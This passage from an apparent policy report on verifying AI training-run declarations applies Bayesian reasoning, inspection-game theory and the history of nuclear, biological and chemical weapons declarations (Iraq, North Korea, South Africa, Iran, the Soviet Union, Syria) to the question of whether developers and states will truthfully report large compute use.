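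In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman chooses the most flattering ones. A small office that reads long reports from many developers could have the same problem, so it would do better to ask for specific figures than for general explanations. The model fits AI companies badly because Milgrom's salesman has only one audience. An AI company may want its model to look small to officials and large to investors, so officials cannot always tell whether it is tempted to understate or overstate the model's size.

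### How much silence should reassure officials

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a number for this. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden run, and that a country with one would report it 5% of the time. Imagine 1,000 such countries. Of the 200 with hidden runs, 10 report them and 190 stay silent, as do the 800 with nothing to report. So 190 of the 990 silent countries have a hidden run. As a formula:

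chance of a hidden run, given silence = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) = 19.2%

Silence has reduced the officials' estimate of the chance of a run from 20% to about 19%. If countries with runs reported them 95% of the time, only 10 of the 810 silent countries would have a run, and the estimate would fall to about 1%. Silence is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a hostile actor has no run, though it is strong evidence in the case of an honest one.

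An independent search that finds 60% of hidden runs and never raises a false alarm would find 114 of the 190 and miss 76. That would leave 876 countries that stayed silent and passed the search, 76 of them with hidden runs, so the estimate would fall to 8.7%. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the search. With no reporting rule, the search would miss 80 of the 200 hidden runs, and the estimate would be 9.1%.

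Even that may be too optimistic, because an actor that works to avoid reporting will probably also work to avoid a search. If the search finds 20% of the hidden runs in countries that reported none, the estimate falls only to 16%. Nobody has good figures for these rates, and there is no record of past hidden runs from which to calculate them. Officials can still use the method to see which of their assumptions matter most.

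When there is a penalty for not reporting, a better search also leads more actors to report, because it raises p in the condition above. Without a penalty, the effect is less certain. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that, under some conditions, people with information disclose more when others do if concealment is costly, but less if disclosure is costly. When disclosure is costly, better outside information can even leave the audience worse off. However, in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) found that public information can encourage companies to disclose more to investors. A government that improves its search should probably also penalise omissions, so that developers do not rely on the search instead of reporting.

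### Inspection games

So far p has been a fixed number, but inspectors choose how hard to look, and the people they inspect respond. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this contest. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates serious work on these games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies. Researchers have since used them to study insurance audits and environmental surveillance, among other things (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*).

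Avenhaus starts with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for not having one is €60. If inspectors check more than 5% of passengers, everyone does better to buy a ticket, and the checks then waste money. If they check fewer, nobody has a financial reason to buy one. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, inspectors check exactly 5%. The share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, which is 2.5% if a check costs €1.50. Some cheating always remains, because inspectors would stop checking if there were none.

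In theory the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. A data-centre operator who hears about an inspection in advance has a similar advantage.

In Avenhaus's arms-control game, a state complies with a treaty if

β < 1 ÷ (1 + d/b)

where β is the chance that a violation escapes detection, d is the state's gain if it does and b is its loss if it does not. If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching a violation. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than 90%.

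This game assumes that a state is worse off if inspectors catch it violating than if it complies. That may be false for AI training, because inspectors might arrive after the model is finished and its owner has copied it. Another of Avenhaus's games fits AI training better, because the violator gains more with each day before discovery. If a full year of undetected violation is worth four times the penalty, the violator breaks even after three months, which is about as long as the 10^26 run described earlier. An annual inspection would not deter such a violator, even if it were certain to find the violation.

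Inspectors can also accuse the innocent. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible, a state in the basic game will sometimes cheat, but inspectors can prevent this by credibly announcing in advance how strict they will be. Checking training reports would produce many false alarms because officials' own estimates of a run's size are so rough. If officials announced how large a mismatch they would investigate, honest developers would know how much error was allowed, but dishonest ones would also know how far they could misstate their figures without being investigated.

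### Why a compliant state might refuse

A state that is obeying the rules may also have a reason to stay silent. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating likely to fail, but not so much that the other side can use what it learns to gain an advantage in a war or an arms race. If one state needs more monitoring than the other can safely accept, they will not reach a deal. In their model, the two states could always agree on enough monitoring if this conflict did not exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

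Their most striking example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and in 2003 it had no such weapons. Yet it kept obstructing inspections, especially of President Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal weapons programmes and protect Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. So Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had them.

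Refusing inspection is weaker evidence of cheating when innocent states also have reason to refuse. Suppose there is again a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse inspection 90% of the time. If innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 82%. If they refuse 60% of the time because inspection would endanger them, a refusal raises it only to 27%. Officials can safely treat a refusal as a sign of guilt only if innocent states can cooperate without endangering themselves. Jelnov et al. (2017) analyse a case in which full inspection would harm some states much more than others, and a rival does not know which kind it faces.

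States may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had fallen. For the same reason, a government could object to an accurate declaration if it has fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe.

States have reached arms control agreements when monitoring revealed little beyond whether they complied. They limited large warships in the 1920s without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of a battleship. In the 1980s, American negotiators planned a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The plan helped the two governments agree on inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

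AI looks harder to monitor than battleships. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that software is intangible and that military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. The same chips can train both a weapons system and a customer-service model, so inspectors may need to see a great deal of legitimate work to rule out a violation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But it argues that a narrower limit on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could work even without an ideal balance between transparency and security. Better technology won't necessarily help, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains.

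Coe and Vaynman's model only partly fits reports of AI training. It assumes that everyone learns at once when a state has armed itself, but a state can finish training an AI model and keep it secret for years. It also deals with two rival states, while most developers would report to their own government. These developers have more reason to worry about leaks to competitors than about an attack, though a leak to a foreign state could lead to both.

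The risk an actor takes by disclosing also depends on what the government asks for. Baker and colleagues think that declarations of who owns large amounts of computing power are less directly useful to competitors and adversaries than other declarations. A list of data centres could still help an attacker choose targets, but they suggest that states could reduce this risk by deterring attacks and shielding the sites. A government that begins by asking about ownership and location may therefore get truthful answers from companies that would refuse to describe their training methods. A covert state programme would still refuse, because its data centre's location may be what it most wants to hide.

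## What nuclear declarations revealed and missed

Inspectors have compared states' nuclear declarations with physical evidence for more than half a century. In that time, several states omitted secret programmes from their declarations. One of these declarations helped inspectors show that a state was hiding plutonium. Most of the others exposed nothing, because the hidden work took place in buildings inspectors never entered.

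### Accounts, samples and inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons and signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then files an initial report on all its nuclear material, updates it as material moves, and gives the agency the design of each declared facility. Inspectors compare these reports with the operators' records, weigh and measure material, seal containers and install cameras. They also take samples, because traces of uranium or plutonium can show what people did in a building. The basic check is an equation:

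material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 35. It should hold 105. If inspectors measure 104, they must decide whether someone took the missing kilogram or the measurements were slightly off. The agency assumes that a crude bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, so one kilogram may not matter much. But at a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, measurement error could hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

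Undeclared material never enters the equation. A secret plant that runs on secret uranium leaves the declared accounts perfectly balanced.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its material into a bomb. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, gives the agency's estimates: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and about a year for low-enriched uranium. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, from 0.7% in nature to a few per cent for most power stations and about 90% for weapons.)

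Inspectors first check a state's initial report through ad hoc inspections, then make routine inspections at declared places. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may cover other places, but it has rarely done so. Until 1991, Roberts writes, the agency saw its job as checking only the material and facilities that states had declared.

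### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's main declared site was Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad with hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank more than 30 metres high. Inspectors could enter four places there: two small reactors, a fuel store and a small fuel-making plant. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, former inspector Rich Hooper recalls that every part of Iraq's weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. The work was done in buildings that inspectors did not visit.

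The programme became known after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors go anywhere. The first team arrived in May and found huge magnets at Tuwaitha, which Iraqi officials said were for physics experiments. The team also photographed a site called Tarmiya, which looked like a chemical plant. A veteran of Oak Ridge, where the United States enriched uranium during the Second World War, studied the photographs and recognised one hall for enriching uranium to about 5% and another for enriching it further.

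On the second visit, inspectors photographed a truck carrying away one of the magnets while Iraqi soldiers shot at them. When a third team arrived in July, Iraq handed over a new declaration in which it admitted what Tarmiya was for. That declaration was still incomplete. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995, Iraq admitted for the first time that in 1990 it had planned to make a bomb from reactor fuel under safeguards. Iraq had declared that fuel correctly, but the accounts could not show how Iraq intended to use it.

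### North Korea's report of 1992

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992, nearly five years late. It filed its initial report on 4 May. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an extract from the agency's published history, describes what was new in the report. The agency had officially known of only one small research reactor and a test assembly. The report added a working 5-megawatt reactor, a fuel plant, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

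Well-informed governments already knew much of this. According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), American intelligence had spotted the 5-megawatt reactor in the 1980s, and the press had reported a suspected plutonium plant in 1989. But North Korea's declaration gave inspectors access to buildings that outsiders had seen only from above.

North Korea also declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. It claimed to have extracted all of it in 1990, in a single operation, from a few damaged fuel rods. Inspectors could test that claim by dating the plutonium. One form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241, and half of it is gone in about 14.3 years. Extraction removes the americium, so whatever has built up since then works as a clock:

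americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

Here t is the number of years since extraction. The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had told the truth, samples taken in the summer of 1992 would all have indicated extraction in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where workers had handled fresh plutonium, and Albright reports that the results indicated separate extractions in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

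The declared plutonium did not match the declared waste either. Extraction leaves traces of plutonium in the waste, and these should contain the same mix of isotopes (varieties of the element) as the extracted plutonium, but the mixes differed. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium and more waste than had been declared, but the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright estimated 6 to 13 kilograms, using intelligence as well as inspection results, and warned that estimates of this kind might be high.

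North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the sealed boxes.

Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, Albright's estimate implies 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres of waste. American satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores near the plant. North Korea had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. Agency officials had visited the other in September 1992 and seen an ordinary one-storey building, but older photographs showed a lower floor that had since been covered with soil.

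On 9 February 1993, the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using a third party's information. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency answered that its own samples had already given it reason to doubt North Korea's initial report, so it could not ignore the photographs. North Korea still refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

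North Korea's false declaration helped the agency justify a special inspection. North Korea had made a precise claim (one operation, in 1990, yielding about 100 grams), and laboratory results contradicted it. The safeguards agreement allowed a special inspection when a state's information was inadequate, and the contradictions showed that it was. Without the declaration, the agency would have had only a foreign government's photographs of a landscaped hill, and a vaguer declaration would have given inspectors less to disprove.

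This is the kind of counterexample that defeats the strong claim, at least for nuclear material. But it depended on inspectors who could enter the plant, and on plutonium that carries a record of its own history. (Whether AI training leaves comparable traces is a separate question.)

Inspectors disproved North Korea's declaration but did not recover the plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct what had happened to the fuel. An agreement with the United States that October froze the declared plants but put off inspection of the waste sites for at least five years, and it collapsed before inspectors reached those sites. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The agency reported in 2022 that it had had no access to the country since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website.

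### South Africa opens its books

South Africa had six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh when its president ordered their destruction in February 1990. Technicians melted down the uranium, and in September 1991 the country signed a safeguards agreement. Its initial report that October listed the nuclear material but did not mention the weapons programme (Heinonen, 2014, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*). A year later inspectors had found no evidence that the report was incomplete, although the figures for uranium-235 at both enrichment plants did not quite add up.

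Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 without creating any, so inspectors can check a plant's output against its input. In a hypothetical example, a plant takes in ten tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235. If it declares 50 kilograms of product at 90% enrichment, that product contains 45 kilograms of uranium-235, and the leftover uranium should contain the other 26, or about 0.26% of its weight. If the leftovers measure only 0.20%, about 6 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing, and the plant may have made more product than it declared.

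On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The government had finished destroying most of its secret weapons documents only the day before, but it gave inspectors all the access they asked for. By September they had examined thousands of the pilot plant's operating records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared. The agency had not yet resolved a discrepancy at the larger plant, which made low-enriched uranium.

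In the PNNL interviews, inspectors describe recalculating 15 years of operations with hand calculators to check the declaration. They had the FBI and other agencies date the paper and ink to make sure the records weren't forged, and they tried to estimate how much uranium lay in thousands of waste drums. The records existed only because the plant's operators had kept them against their own rules. A state with something to hide would presumably have burned them, leaving inspectors little to check the declaration against.

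Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, says in the interviews that the agency itself would have had to expose the weapons programme if de Klerk had not, because South Africa held far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. He may be right, but the agency had known the quantity since 1991, and its 1992 report did not mention weapons.

### Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003, they found a pilot enrichment plant with more than 100 centrifuges and an underground plant designed for over 50,000. Building the plants in secret did not in itself break Iran's agreement with the agency, which at the time did not require Iran to declare a plant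 until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The American state laws that require a report only when a developer releases its model have a similar gap. Iran had, however, failed to report 1.8 tonnes of uranium that it imported in 1991. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had been working on centrifuges for 18 years and had secretly enriched uranium and separated a small amount of plutonium.

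Libya approached Britain and the United States in March 2003 to discuss giving up its secret weapons programmes. That October, while the talks continued, Western governments found centrifuge parts bound for Libya on a ship they had diverted to Italy. Libya publicly renounced the programmes on 19 December. Inspectors then learned of imports it had never reported, including about 1.7 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Analysts still disagree about whether the seizure or the prospect of sanctions ending did more to persuade Libya.

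South Korea had hidden far less. In August 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, and had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. South Korea had just accepted stricter reporting rules, and inspectors had already asked about traces of plutonium in samples they took in the 1990s.

Syria had declared one tiny research reactor near Damascus. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert at Dair Alzour, and in April 2008 the United States published intelligence that it had been a reactor. Inspectors made their only visit that June. Syria had already cleared the ruins, but the inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

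### How the secrets came out

| State | What it left out of its declarations | Source of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Enrichment and weapons work | Inspection with special powers; foreign intelligence |
| North Korea, 1992 | Plutonium and waste | Inspection, then foreign intelligence |
| Iran, 2002 | Natanz (not yet due); uranium imports and experiments | Opposition group, then inspection |
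| South Africa, 1993 | Dismantled weapons programme | The state's own report |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges and uranium imports | Foreign intelligence, interdicted shipment and the state's own report |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small past experiments | The state's own report, after questions from inspectors |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor | Foreign intelligence |

North Korea is the only case in which ordinary inspectors uncovered a major violation by testing a declaration. Roberts similarly finds that the agency detected only North Korea's violation among the four most prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity, although the agency appeared to be meeting its own targets for timely detection in all four.

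The three governments that reported themselves had little to lose by disclosing, compared with a state running an active weapons programme. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs, Libya was trading its programme away, and South Korea's experiments had been small and had ended. Their disclosures are therefore not evidence that a government will report a weapons programme it intends to keep.

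The table also contains only the programmes that somebody discovered. Nobody can calculate from it how often inspectors or spies succeed, and a detection rate based on it would be too high, because it omits any programme that every method failed to detect. But it also omits any government that considered cheating and decided that inspectors would catch it, and to that extent it understates the value of inspection.

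### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the agency spent several years working out how to look for things that states had not declared, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that states can add to the first. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, including those that hold no nuclear material. It must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making and processing nuclear fuel, and its manufacture and export of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also ask to take samples at other places. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe hundreds of buildings at Tuwaitha instead of four places.

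The protocol has had some success. South Korea made its disclosure in 2004, within months of adopting it. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2016 to 2021, and inspectors used it to take samples at places Iran had not declared. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board recalled that inspectors had detected nuclear material at some of those places.

But states can refuse the protocol. Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Syria had not accepted it when Israel bombed Dair Alzour. Even where the protocol applies, inspectors need a reason to visit most places away from nuclear sites, and someone has to tell them about a hidden building before they can ask to see it. A state can also do much of the work of designing a bomb without nuclear material, and the protocol covers little of that work.

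It also takes a lot of work to apply. Roberts reports that in 2010 the agency carried out 1,750 inspections but made only 142 visits under the protocol's access rules. According to an EU statement to the agency's board, the number of states the agency had cleared of undeclared activity was 75 in 2026, the same as in 2024, with another 63 under evaluation.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

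The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and by mid-September inspectors had had virtually no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA: Almost no nuclear inspections in Iran for six months* (2026). They did inspect the Bushehr power station in September. In early December, Iran's nuclear chief said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that its Supreme Leader had not authorised talks, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

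The International Atomic Energy Agency's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60% is 440.9 kilograms. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They cannot tell whether Iran has moved it or enriched it further.

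Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's stance "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

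Iran has reason to keep the location of any surviving plant secret whether or not it is building a bomb, much as Saddam Hussein had reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than a refusal from a country that nobody had bombed. North Korea also cited military danger in 1993, pointing to an American exercise with South Korea, but by then inspectors had samples that contradicted its report. Inspectors have nothing comparable from the Isfahan plant, so the agency cannot tell whether Iran's declaration of it is true.

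## What chemical and biological weapons declarations revealed and missed

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon, and members of both file declarations. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors to check them. The Soviet Union belonged to the biological treaty for the last 16 years of its existence and ran a huge biological weapons programme the whole time, which its declarations did not reveal. Inspectors knew within months that Syria's 2013 chemical declaration had gaps, but they could not find much of what it left out until the government fell.

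### Annual reports without inspectors

The biological treaty took effect in 1975 and had 189 members by September 2025. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. No international organisation enforces the treaty. It has only a support unit, which members agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three people to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

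In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion. By 15 April each year, a state is supposed to describe its main biological laboratories and defence programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and any past work on weapons. A state that ignores the deadline faces no penalty.

Participation has risen slowly. Members filed 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), which covers the treaty's meetings. They had filed 108 in 2025 by 12 September. A missing report is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because many of the states that don't file probably have little biotechnology and few officials to fill in forms, and a state with a secret programme can still file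 on time.

Nobody has the job of checking the reports that states file under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation, doubts about accuracy and completeness, a lack of analysis and restricted access among the reporting system's weaknesses. Each state decides whether the public may read its report. According to CBW Events, specialists broadly agree that the reports are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying. Asking for more detail might make the reports more useful but lead fewer states to file them. Compiling a report does have some value at home, because it makes ministries find out what their own country's laboratories are doing.

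Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. This is close to the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe. More recently, Russian objections over the role of observers have limited the treaty's annual meetings to procedural decisions, according to CBW Events.

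### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes whose main purpose was to develop biological weapons. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They sent doctors to America in 1988 to present this account, and some Western scientists found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been at the time of the leak. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of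 the plant, and livestock had died farther along the same line.

The Soviet Union filed annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention from 1987. It listed several laboratories that worked on weapons but described their work as peaceful or defensive. Inspectors could have used the list to decide where to go, but the convention had no inspectors. An AI developer could similarly give the true location of a data centre but misdescribe what it trains there.

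Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account of the programme after he defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied working on weapons, but the experts saw equipment that made little sense for anything else. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail.

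That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia also admitted in its annual report that an offensive programme had run from 1946 to March 1992, but gave few details. The United States still complains that Russia's reports do not show whether it destroyed or converted everything from that programme. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, before outsiders had entered Russia's military laboratories.

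This history supports the sceptics' strong claim. Russia corrected the record only after defectors described the programme and the government changed, and the earlier declarations played no visible part in exposing it. But this evidence covers only declarations that nobody had the power to check.

### Declarations and inspections under the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. It must then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch.

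Members also file annual declarations about their civilian chemical industry, because many weapons ingredients also have civilian uses. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists with different thresholds for declaration and inspection. Phosgene, for example, killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes.

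The OPCW has typically carried out about 240 industry inspections a year. Inspectors usually give a few days' notice, then tour the plant and compare its equipment and records with the declaration. They choose only from plants that governments have declared.

Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host cannot refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and keep the team out of the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. In that time, the host could remove a truckload of shells, though perhaps not every chemical trace.

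No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A member that did might have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site and could face a retaliatory demand for an inspection. If inspectors found nothing, a guilty state could also claim they had cleared it.

The treaty has been much more successful with weapons that states were willing to give up. Eight members declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it. Russia and the United States held most of it. Both wanted to get rid of these weapons, but neither would have relied on the other's word. The declarations gave inspectors an inventory to check the destruction against.

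### Syria's declaration of 2013

Until 2013 Syria denied having chemical weapons, including in a formal statement to a UN committee. That August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, and reportedly killed 1,127 people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also declared 46 facilities at 26 locations, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). Ships took the most dangerous chemicals out of the country during a civil war. Specialists destroyed some aboard an American ship, and commercial plants in Finland, Britain and Texas processed others (Congressional Research Service, *Syria's Chemical Weapons*). By September 2014 inspectors had verified the destruction of 13 production, mixing and filling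 facilities (Trapp, 2015, in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). They later confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The declaration was incomplete, but it led to the removal of many weapons that Assad could otherwise have used.

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to investigate gaps and contradictions. The team interviewed people from the programme, took samples and compared the results with what Syria had declared. According to OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*, it made 25 visits to the country, held more than 70 interviews and collected more than 160 samples. Under this questioning, Syria admitted to:

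- another production facility and four more research facilities
- research on five more chemical agents
- several thousand more munitions
- significant amounts of undeclared agent

Syria amended its declaration 20 times, a senior official told the UN Security Council in 2025. With each amendment, Syria conceded that the previous version was wrong or incomplete, but inspectors could not tell how much was still missing. In late 2020, for instance, they sampled several large containers and found an agent Syria had never declared making. According to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, 'gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies' remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021), Syria's explanation did not account for the results, so the inspectors opened another formal issue.

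The number of open issues barely changed after that. It was 19 in March 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Stockpile Declaration Still Incomplete*, and 20 at the end of that year, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. When Assad fell in December 2024, it was 19 again. Newly discovered issues had replaced the few that the team settled.

Inspectors had the formal right to go anywhere in Syria immediately, but the government refused entry to one of the assessment team's lead experts and to the separate team that identified who had carried out chemical attacks. Access became so limited that the OPCW cut its presence and related spending by more than 80% between 2018 and 2023, according to its *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024).

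The chemical attacks were strong evidence against Syria's declaration because, as the director-general pointed out, "chemical weapons can only be used if they are possessed." Investigators held Syrian forces responsible for nine of the attacks.

In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues, and Syria did neither. In April 2021, members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the organisation (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025)). Losing these rights did Assad very little harm, and Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect him from harsher measures.

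Inspection still made a large difference. Soviet officials could repeat a false account of their biological work for years because nobody could enter the buildings or question the staff. Under inspection, Syria had to keep changing its account, which gave inspectors more claims to test. But while the government obstructed them, inspectors could show that the declaration was incomplete but could not fill in what was missing.

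### What inspectors found after Assad

After the change of government, the OPCW said that more than 100 further locations might have been involved in chemical weapons work. This list of places to check relied partly on information from other governments, and nobody has confirmed weapons work at every one. The new authorities could not supply a better list because, according to the OPCW, they did not know what their predecessors had left out.

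Inspectors returned in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, including some of the original 26, and concluded that at least four places might need to be declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). At one place they found two chemical agents or their residues in decaying barrels buried in the soil. At another, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

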